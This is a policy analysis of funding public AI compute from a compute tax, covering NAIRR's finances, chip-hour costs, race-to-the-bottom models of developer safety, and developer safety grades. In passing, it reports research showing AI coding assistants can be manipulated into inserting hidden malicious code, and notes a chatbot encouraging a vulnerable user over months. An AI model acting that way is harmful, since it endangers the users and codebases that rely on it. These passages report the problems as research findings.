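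MeriTalk reports that NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. It pools government-funded machines with chip time and software from companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). A programme for people who can't afford frontier computing therefore depends partly on gifts that the industry's largest companies can stop making.

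The pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. In September NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35m over five years to run an operations centre with colleagues in Texas. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre's job is to coordinate the suppliers, run a single website for applicants and support users. The award's $7m a year is about an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations. It doesn't pay for machines or research, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for bids.

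NSF has separate money for regional centres. According to its funding notice, it expects to make about ten awards from a fund of up to $100m, with no more than one for each state or group of states. If it divided the full sum equally, each centre would get about $10m to cover equipment, staff and training.

Bruch reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. The service's total capacity is 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, according to a listing by Granted AI, a grant-search company. If that figure refers to the type of arithmetic typically used in AI training, it equals roughly 3,800 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, released in 2022.

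Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. A House bill to do so passed the science committee 29–0 in June 2026 (LegiScan, *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then left until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). The Senate version would put NAIRR under NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure but does not specify an amount of funding. That office spent $249m on all its programmes in 2025, a little over half the yearly cost of the task force's plan.

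### The terms for start-ups

Start-ups can apply to the pilot only if they have a federal grant, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a guide from a government supercomputing centre near Chicago. The task force had recommended a similar rule, naming two federal schemes, SBIR and STTR, that fund research by small companies. The U.S. Senate bill would keep the federal funding requirement, though the heads of NSF and the White House science office could admit other applicants.

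The grant requirement keeps out shell companies and saves NSF from vetting every applicant. It also keeps out start-ups that have relied on private investors rather than grants, as most would-be frontier developers do. The Senate bill loosens the ownership test by setting aside the federal rule that counts affiliated companies together when deciding whether a firm is small. That would help start-ups with large investors, but a subsidiary of L could also qualify if it had a federal grant, an outcome that Britain's rules for connected brewers were designed to prevent.

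The pilot requires open and publishable results. Columbia University's staff guide, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, adds that teams should make everything a project produces public as far as possible. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals. Anyone who expected to produce intellectual property they could sell had to make arrangements with the chip supplier.

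Requiring developers to publish their results in return for free chip time is sensible if the aim is research, because everyone can use the results. The requirement suits a competitor badly, because if S's only advantage over L is a better training method, S would have to reveal that method to L to get the chip time.

The pilot also provides chips but no money. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants were expected to have their own research funding. They could request any amount of compute, but each supplier could set its own eligibility rules, and a project that needed more than a machine could spare would get what was available elsewhere. Projects now last 12 months, but S needs chips for as long as it operates, so it couldn't build its business on such an allocation.

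The Senate bill would allow cost-based charges for some users, alongside a free tier. If start-ups had to pay the full cost, the programme would help them find chips but wouldn't make the chips cheaper.

### Other governments' programmes

Several other governments have similar programmes, with different rules for companies. The table uses the sums governments had announced by the end of 2025.

| Programme | Money | Who can use it |
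|---|---|---|
| California's CalCompute | None guaranteed by the law that created it | The plan has to settle this |
| New York's Empire AI | More than $500m, public and private | Researchers at member universities and institutes |
| UK AI Research Resource | About £1bn for expansion by 2030 | Researchers and some small companies |
| EU AI factories | About €10bn for 2021–27, including supercomputers | Researchers, start-ups and other companies |
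| EU AI gigafactories | €20bn planned, public and private | Companies and researchers, on terms still to be set |

California's programme is the least advanced. Under the state's safety law, SB 53, a group of experts is to design a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature pays for the work. New York already has machines in Buffalo, but built them for academics. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

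The EU does the most for start-ups. Its AI factories are supercomputing centres that offer small companies free computing time for research and development, along with technical help. Start-ups can apply without an existing research grant. The gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would provide much of the funding. Those investors will want paying customers, so small developers may get access to chips without a discount.

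### How much computing $1.3bn buys

Rental prices for an H100 have ranged from about $2 to $8 an hour since 2023, depending on the supplier, the contract and the shortage of chips at the time. At $3 an hour, the $1.3bn from the example tax would rent 433 million chip-hours, enough to run about 49,000 chips continuously for a year. The same money would rent about 74,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour, or fewer than 19,000 at $8.

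| Use of chip time | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1m | $3m |
| Main training of DeepSeek's V3 | 2.8m | $8m |
| NAIRR's listed capacity for a year | 33m | $99m |
| Training of xAI's Grok 4 | about 350m | about $1.05bn |
| Everything the example tax raises in a year | 433m | $1.3bn |

Voltage Park is a cloud company, and NSF announced its gift as a contribution to many science and engineering projects. The whole gift would have covered about a third of the main training run for DeepSeek-V3, which used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations and assumes the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

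So the entire revenue would pay for one training run at the scale of the 2025 frontier, with a little left over. The developer would still need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute behind leading models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a run at the end of 2026 would need several times the compute the fund could rent.

Buying chips would provide more computing for the same money. If a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and networking, $1.3bn pays for 26,000 chips. Over the six years that the task force allowed for equipment, they could supply nearly 1.4 billion chip-hours, though paying for power and staff would reduce that number. By the sixth year, the chips would be several generations old. They would still be fine for a university course or for studying a small model, but a frontier developer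 using them would be at a disadvantage.

The president's 2027 budget request includes a similar sum, $1.2bn, for seven AI supercomputers at federal laboratories, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50bn to $60bn, so the example tax would pay for about 2.5% of one.

A tax on real developers might raise much more than $1.3bn. But how much compute the revenue buys, relative to what those developers use, depends on the size of the tax compared with the price of chip time. If the tax adds 5% to that price, the revenue buys a twentieth as much compute as the taxed developers use, however large the industry becomes.

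The tax in the example is far heavier. If one unit of chip time rents for $5m, a $10m tax on it is twice the rent, and the revenue would rent 260 units, twice what L, M and S use together. The fund looks powerful in the example because the tax is so large relative to the cost of chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7bn on compute in 2024. A $1.3bn fund would have been less than a fifth of that, even though L, M and S have a combined revenue several times OpenAI's that year.

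### Researchers, small firms and frontier challengers

The pilot's allocations are worth roughly $30,000 to $500,000 per project, according to Granted AI. Even if every project got the maximum, the task force's $433m a year would support more than 860 projects, about as many as the pilot reached in two and a half years.

Some of this work bears directly on safety. In one project from NSF's two-year review, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A group at Northeastern University is building a service that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large models. Neither project needs to train a frontier model. Some safety questions do require access to one, and public compute won't help answer them unless L also lets outsiders study its models.

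The money could also help companies that adapt existing models. A $500,000 allocation provides about 167,000 chip-hours, enough to fine-tune a large open model for a specialised job such as reading medical scans. A government with $433m could also fund hundreds of these projects if it dropped the requirement to publish the results.

This wouldn't necessarily weaken L. If a start-up builds its product on L's model and pays L for each use, public chip time may bring L another customer. Competition benefits more when start-ups can build on a model that L doesn't control. According to an NSF newsletter, NSF has put up $75m and NVIDIA $77m for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to develop fully open models for science. A public fund could support general-purpose open models in the same way, though open release carries risks.

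Funding a new frontier competitor is much harder. If $1.3bn were split among hundreds of applicants, none would get anything close to a frontier training run. The same money would pay for one company's run at last year's scale, but officials would have to pick that company, explain the choice to everyone else, and probably pick it again the next year.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that public compute could support many developers close behind the leaders, if following them stays cheap. Its V3 model kept up with the leaders, yet the main training run would cost about $8m at $3 per chip-hour, less than 1% of the fund. But that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, staff, and DeepSeek's own cluster of chips. V3 also came out when a leading run used far less compute than it does now. Public chip time could plausibly keep several developers a generation behind L, which would limit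 what L can charge for older abilities, but it wouldn't give any of them a model that matches L's newest one.

### Who gains from the spending

Much of the money would go back to the companies that supply chips and cloud computing, some of which own frontier laboratories or large stakes in them. If the government rents from a cloud company that owns L, that company gets back part of the tax as sales. This benefits the company less than a tax refund would, because it has to provide the chips and keeps only the profit. The government can reduce the problem by holding open tenders and using university computing centres. The task force recommended using several suppliers, chosen through competitive calls, and didn't want NAIRR's operator to run all the machines itself.

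The damage is greater when chips are scarce. If factories can't make more this year, a government that rents 49,000 chips takes them from other customers and raises the price for the rest. L probably has long-term contracts and its own data centres. S rents by the month, so the programme leaves it worse off unless it wins an allocation.

Public chip time may also replace chips that the winners would have paid for anyway. The pilot's applicants already have research funding, and some could presumably have rented chips themselves, though fewer. NSF says the pilot enabled work that otherwise "may have been difficult or impossible". That is believable for a small college, but NSF hasn't compared the winners with similar teams that missed out.

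The evidence on small research grants is better. In a 2017 study, the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for grants from the Department of Energy's small-business programme. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. Later grants of about $1m had little effect. The early grants seem to have worked by paying for a prototype that investors could judge. A modest amount of chip time might do the same for an AI start-up, though AI companies now raise money under very different conditions.

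Public compute can help entrants even when it only replaces chip time they would have rented. Under the flat tax, S would lose $14m after cutting back to six units. Suppose the government gives S three free units of chip time, worth $15m, but still charges the $10m tax on each because they do as much harm as any others. S then rents three units instead of six and makes a $1m profit. The allocation works like a fixed credit that S can spend only on chips.

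If the government made all of S's chip time free, S would pay only the tax and its other expenses on each unit, so it would use 8.5 units instead of six. The extra 2.5 units would be worth about $19m more than their full cost but would do $25m of harm. A fixed allocation smaller than S's own needs avoids this, as long as S can't resell the time.

### When public compute cancels the tax

Spending the revenue on compute adds back some of what the tax removes. Let p be the price of a unit of chip time and t the tax on it. Developers use Q units before the tax and Q′ after it. Suppose they keep their total spending on compute the same, so that

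(p + t) × Q′ = p × Q

The tax raises t × Q′, which buys t × Q′ / p units of public compute. Adding these to the developers' own units gives

Q′ + t × Q′ / p = (p + t) × Q′ / p = Q

Total compute returns to its original level. It ends up higher than before if developers respond less strongly to the tax, and lower if they respond more strongly. The calculation assumes that public units don't replace private ones and that chip prices stay the same.

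This is fine if public users do much less dangerous things with the chips. A thousand university projects on crop diseases don't carry the risk of a frontier training run, and some projects may reduce the risk from other people's models. But the more the government uses the fund to create competitors for L, the more the public compute resembles the compute that the government taxes. In the example, 260 units used the way L uses its own would cause $2.6bn of harm, twice the revenue that paid for them. The government therefore has a good reason to spend only part of the revenue on chips and to favour research over frontier training.

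### Relying on a shrinking tax

If the tax works, developers use less compute and the fund gets less money. If they used a fifth less, revenue would fall from $1.3bn to $1.04bn. This would affect researchers, because they plan their work over several years and their machines need power and staff however much the tax raises.

A government can guard against a fall in revenue by committing to spend less than it expects to collect. In the example, the task force's plan costs a third of the revenue, so the tax could pay for it unless compute use fell by more than two-thirds. The government could also set money aside in years when revenue is high.

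The political problem is harder to fix. Universities that depended on the tax would have a reason to oppose anything that shrank its base, including rules that made frontier training rarer. Similarly, after the American tobacco settlement, many states borrowed against the payments they expected. The lenders, and the states that still relied on the payments, then stood to lose if people smoked less.

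Public compute would also have to compete with more popular uses of the money. Faivre and Cen describe Kelly's AI Horizon Fund as paying for infrastructure, environmental repairs and help for workers. They also mention a plan by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to share the gains from owning AI companies with the public. They themselves suggest spending tax revenue on regulators. *A Framework for America’s AI Future*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, proposes a five-year suspension of a tax break for equipment in AI data centres. The money would go to a fund, run by a board of employers, workers and officials, that would retrain workers and help employers keep them.

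The example tax would cover an $80m credit for each of L, M and S, which costs $240m, and the task force's public compute plan, which costs $433m a year. That would leave $627m for workers, regulators or payments to the public. But the few hundred research teams and start-ups that would use public compute have far fewer votes than the workers who expect AI to take their jobs, so a legislature that needs to make cuts may well cut public compute first.

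## When helping entrants raises total risk

The example has mostly assumed that a unit of compute causes $10m of harm whoever uses it. But some developers may be more careful than others, and a new competitor may change how carefully the existing ones work. A flat tax on compute accounts for neither effect because it charges careful and careless developers the same rate. A government that helps S enter the market could therefore raise total risk, even if S pays the tax in full.

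### Adding up the risk

When an entrant joins the market, total risk changes by

q_e × (r_e − d × r_i) + Q × Δr_i

Here q_e is the entrant's activity, and r_e and r_i are the risks per unit of the entrant's and the incumbents' activity. Each unit of the entrant's activity displaces d units of the incumbents' activity. Q is the incumbents' remaining activity, and Δr_i is the change in their risk per unit once they face the entrant.

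Suppose S enters with 10 units of compute and takes enough customers from L that L uses five fewer units, so d is 0.5. Let r_i be 1, where 1 represents $10m of expected harm a year. If L and M stay as careful as before and S's risk is 1.5 per unit, total risk rises by 10, or $100m a year. If S's risk is 0.6 per unit, total risk still rises by 1, even though S is a good deal safer than its rivals. At 0.4, total risk falls by 1. S reduces total risk only if its risk per unit is less than half of L's, because each unit S uses removes only half a unit of L's.

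A young developer probably displaces less than that. L earns $200m from each unit, so if S took all of its $200m in sales from L, L would need only one unit fewer. That makes d 0.1, and S would have to be more than ten times as safe as L. If S's sales later reached $2bn on the same ten units, d would be 1 and S would have to be only slightly safer than L. An entrant is therefore most likely to add to total risk in its early years, when it uses a lot of compute for training and has few customers, which is also when it most needs relief.

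The incumbents' response can easily outweigh all this. After S displaces five units, L and M together use 115, so a 1% change in their risk per unit changes total risk by 1.15.

| S's risk per unit | L and M as careful as before | L and M 1% riskier | L and M 1% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +10 | +11.15 | +8.85 |
| 0.6 | +1 | +2.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | −1 | +0.15 | −2.15 |

For the two safer versions of S, a 1% change in the incumbents' care can decide whether entry raises or lowers total risk. For the riskiest version, L and M would have to become almost 9% safer to offset S's entry. Nobody can measure AI risk to anywhere near 1% precision, so it matters a lot whether competition makes incumbents more or less careful.

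### More competitors, less caution

Most economic models of an AI race predict that competition makes developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. In its model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

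Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous. If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

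Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. If capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety (μ = 6) and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. If μ is 1, the same change raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72%.

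In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time. A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. The threshold rises with N for two reasons. Each lab bears a smaller share of the hazard that its own speed adds, and it has more rivals to take the prize from.

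| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Gan assumes that a new lab doesn't change the industry's hazard at any given speed, so the whole increase in risk comes from labs racing harder. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each additional lab up to five, the most Gan tried.

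The percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability. The results also depend heavily on the advantage of being first. If a head start counted for half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49%, which is lower than the risk with two labs in the table. Making first place less valuable might therefore reduce risk more than keeping out a third developer.

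In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the industry's total resources are held fixed and divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

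In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many firms but less likely when there are few, because they can also do more safety work. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that governments might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the example, this would mean giving credits to L, M and S and charging any further developer an entry fee, which is nearly the opposite of what most proposals to help small developers would do.

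### How close the entrant gets

The labs in Gan's model are equals, but S is far behind L. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. If e is 1 and L leads M by 0.6, the probability of disaster is 40%. If government help for M cuts the lead to 0.3, the probability rises to 70%. Helping S doesn't change the probability unless S overtakes M.

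Relief too small to threaten L's position probably won't make L hurry. But relief that helps M catch up, which would do the most for competition, would also do the most harm in this model. A government can't create competitive pressure without some risk that L responds by cutting corners.

But developers in these models make one choice at the start and can't react to each other afterwards. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms see each other's progress and decide when to stop for good. A monopolist stops when going a little further would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the added risk of disaster. Two firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They still stop eventually if the danger grows large enough compared with the profits, because each firm knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

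But if the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until a disaster happens. Neither firm wants to stop first, also, if each thinks its rival may be reckless enough never to stop. S could make this distrust worse if the other firms know little about S.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow the two firms to pause and restart. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If the danger beyond that point is low, both firms always race. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Even when the leader holds back, a firm that is behind races to catch up, but this adds no risk in itself because risk depends only on the leader's capability. That assumption suits dangers that only the most advanced model can pose, but fits badly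 if S's weaker model could also help someone build a weapon.

Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about whether developers should know how far their rivals have got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own: with two teams and μ and e at 1, its probability rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh consider secrecy dangerous because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that openness can reduce or increase risk, since rivals may relax if they discover that they are far apart but race harder if they discover that they are close.

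Frontier developers make decisions over several years and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic. An audited record of each developer's compute would help developers see whether their rivals were slowing down. A small-developer exemption from the tax should therefore waive the payment but keep the reporting requirement, at least for any developer that might approach the frontier.

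### Choosing whom to help

A government might try to avoid the problem by helping only careful entrants. Jensen and colleagues used their model, described earlier, to test what happens when one developer gets cheaper compute than another. Performance, p, and safety, s, depend on compute as follows:

- p = B × X_p^β
- s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on each, A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α, β and θ mean the same as before. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is its odds of not causing a disaster.

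If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, that factor is about 0.84. A developer's chance of causing a disaster would then rise from 10% to nearly 12%, even though it had doubled its spending on safety. More expensive compute can therefore make developers safer in such a case, and a discount for S can do the reverse.

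In the simulations that compare different recipients, the subsidised developer pays half as much for compute as its rival. A low tax band would give S a similar advantage. If chip time rents for $5m a unit, S would pay $7m for each unit, including tax, and L would pay $15m for its next one.

Suppose one developer gets more performance than another from the same compute. When performance and safety conflict strongly, helping this stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one. The stronger developer can use its bigger lead to spend more on safety, whereas the weaker one still has a strong incentive to neglect it. If the conflict is very strong, helping neither is safest. When there is little conflict and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one can be better because it no longer has to neglect safety to keep up.

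Now suppose the developers are equally productive but one believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree enough, helping the more worried developer makes disaster less likely than helping its rival. When their beliefs are closer, helping the more worried developer often raises the risk. If S is only slightly more careful, giving it cheap compute puts pressure on L, which may cut back on safety by more than S adds.

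The result can even reverse if S is careful only because it would lose more in a disaster. In that case, helping the less careful developer was safer under many of the assumptions Jensen and colleagues tried, because that developer responds more strongly to competition and easing the pressure on it does more good. A very large subsidy to either developer also makes the outcome safe, because the other can no longer compete, but this amounts to paying for a monopoly.

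Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving their model for many sets of parameter values and did not prove them in general. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the market. A fixed credit of $80m would have no effect on the developers in the model, because it doesn't change the price of compute. In practice, the credit would still affect risk by keeping S in the market. A low band would also keep S in the market, but it would give S cheaper compute to race with, which is another reason to prefer the credit.

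Gan's results cast doubt on whether one careful developer can make the rest careful. If one of three labs slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, the others would cut the share of compute they spend on capability from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding every lab would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a cautious public project can help by encouraging private developers to be more careful. A government that wanted to fund a new competitor could fund such a project, but it would have to keep the project cautious while rivals pulled ahead.

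### Developers with little to lose

An entrant may also be less careful because it has less to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can collect only the $30,000, so the person has no reason to treat the accident as worse than one that causes $30,000 of harm. A company in this position may take on a dangerous activity it should have avoided, and may then spend too little on safety. This problem raises both q_e and r_e in the formula for total risk.

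Suppose a small developer, S, is worth $2bn, a large one, L, is worth $200bn, and each has a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm. A safety measure costing $20m would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected harm from each developer by $50m, so both should adopt it. L could pay for the full $10bn, so it expects to save $50m and buys the measure. S's owners can lose only their $2bn, so they expect to save $10m, which is less than the measure costs, and don't buy it.

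L also has too little incentive to be careful when the harm is catastrophic. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, halving a 1% chance of it is worth $5bn to society, $1bn to L and still $10m to S. L would therefore turn down a measure costing $2bn. Both companies are judgment-proof for the largest risks, but L still has a much stronger reason than S to be careful.

The legal rule also affects how much care companies take. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that companies with very few assets then take no care, and that care increases with assets. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, so taking proper care removes its liability. Companies take full care at a lower level of assets than under strict liability, although the poorest still don't.

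MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell's model treats care as costing effort, not money. But safety work at an AI company costs money. If a disaster bankrupts S, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so S doesn't bear the whole cost of being careful. This could make it spend more than Shavell's model implies. With a 1% annual chance of disaster, the effect is tiny, because S would have kept the money in 99 years out of 100.

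A tax on compute partly makes up for weak liability because S pays it before anything goes wrong and can't escape it by going bankrupt later. The flat tax limits how many units S uses, though it doesn't reward S for being careful with each one. Exempting S removes that limit. In the earlier example, S uses six units when it pays the full tax and 11 when it pays nothing. If its risk per unit is 1.5 times L's, the five extra units cause $75m of harm a year.

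If the tax rate also depended on safety measures, an exemption would remove S's reason to adopt them too. Minimum asset or insurance requirements could restore some of the incentive, but, as Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), they may shut out companies with few assets.

### How entry could make AI safer

Competition could also make incumbents safer if customers care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that sells access to its model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so the seller has a reason to invest in safety. More competition between the buyers generally increases that investment.

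This is a good argument for helping start-ups that build products on L's model, but it applies less to helping S, which would compete with L itself. S could still win customers by offering a more reliable model and force L to match it. But a bank that buys an AI model wants one that doesn't leak its data or give its clients bad advice. It has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon. Competition for customers is therefore likely to improve some kinds of safety much more than the kind the tax is meant to address.

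Several developers may also monitor one another. S's researchers would have the skill and the motive to find flaws in L's model and publish them. A regulator could compare the two companies' test results and accident records, whereas with one developer it would have little basis for comparison. Staff who thought L was reckless could leave to work for S.

Developers can also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each either release a new AI technology immediately or test it first. If one firm releases early, the other learns something about whether its own similar technology is safe. Each may therefore wait for the other to go first, and competition sometimes makes them more cautious than would be best for the two of them together.

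In the same model, firms can end up racing to release untested technology. This is more likely when the first firm to release wins many more customers, and when the two firms' technologies are alike. Similar technologies will probably both be safe or both be unsafe, so a firm that waits is more likely to find that a safe rival has already taken its customers. By this reasoning, an entrant that copies L's methods, for example by distilling L's AI model, would intensify the race more than one with a different approach. A different approach might have its own weaknesses, but the two firms' AI models would be less likely to fail in the same way.

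A monopoly isn't necessarily careful either. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a monopolist's decision about when to release matches society's interest only if

(harm to others that it doesn't pay for) / (harm it pays for) = (customers' gain) / (its profit)

Suppose L would earn $2bn from a safe model and its customers would gain a further $4bn. An unsafe model would do $50bn of harm, of which L would have to pay $5bn. L is too eager to release because the harm it would not pay for is nine times the harm it would pay for, while its customers' gain is only twice its own. L would have to be liable for about $16.7bn before its interests matched society's, and removing S from the market would not bring L's liability any closer to that figure.

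L might also become careless because nobody threatens its position. Its managers could put off safety work along with everything else. The race models leave this out because they assume that every developer looks after its own interests well. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development at the frontier, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. If L slowed down and had no competitors, it would have more time for safety research but less reason to convince anyone that it was using the time well.

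The danger from entry is smaller if the entrant can't get ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Gan found that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. None could gain a lead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added. The rule that users of American public compute must publish their results may therefore have a safety benefit. But Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publication can also help people misuse the technology, so a government would have to decide which findings to withhold.

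## Whether small and new developers are less careful

If entrants are careless, that is a good reason to withhold tax relief from them. But a developer can be small, new or behind the frontier without being all three. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of the largest developers, with some of the best models. Alibaba is a large, long-established company whose models trail those of the American leaders. The design of tax relief also affects which companies benefit, since a revenue threshold helps small developers, while an exemption based on compute mostly helps those behind the frontier.

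### Grades for nine developers

The fullest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades about twice a year. For this edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

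| Developer | Founded | Home | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | 2.66 (C+) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | 2.28 (C) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | UK, US-owned | 2.01 (C) | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | US | 1.32 (D+) | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | 0.88 (D-) | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | China | 0.87 (D-) | C- | No |
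| xAI | 2023 | US | 0.65 (F) | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | 0.47 (F) | D- | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | 0.33 (F) | F | No |

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Five of the nine developers have published one. The same five publish at least some results from tests for dangerous abilities, although one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's. The other four gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess. Even among the leaders, none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help a person do harm, and almost none had let a truly independent body review its safety tests.

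Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are probably the smallest of the nine. Their average score is 0.56, against 1.63 for the other six, which seems to support the view that small developers are less careful.

### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell a developer with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish its practices. It also can't check most of what companies tell it. Important precautions, such as how well a company protects its models from theft, are mostly secret.

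This probably hurts small developers, because writing a long safety framework, answering a survey and reporting to international bodies all take staff, and a company with a few hundred employees has fewer people to spare. Completing the institute's own survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A careful developer could reasonably refuse to sign that statement.

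The grades for current harms depend less on paperwork. They draw on safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, military work and the record of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, well above Meta's D-, even though Meta has a safety framework and they don't. Mistral and DeepSeek still did badly. So some of the gap between large and small developers comes from what they publish, but probably not all of it.

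Benchmarks have their own limits. One reviewer dismissed passing them as "basic functionality", and a chatbot can do well on a standard test and still encourage a vulnerable user over months of conversation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify that any particular model is safe in use. They are even weaker evidence of the chance of a catastrophe, which is the harm the tax is meant to price.

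### Size, country and distance from the frontier

The four companies outside the United States and Britain average 0.64, compared with 1.78 for the five American-owned companies. All four release open-weight models and trail the American leaders, and the three small developers are among them. If the small developers score badly, the cause could be their size, their country's rules, their decision to release weights or their distance from the frontier.

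We can't separate these explanations with only nine companies, because the three smallest and the four from China and France are nearly the same companies. If the ranking were random, the three smallest would place this low or lower about once in 21 tries, and the four from China and France would do so about once in 32.

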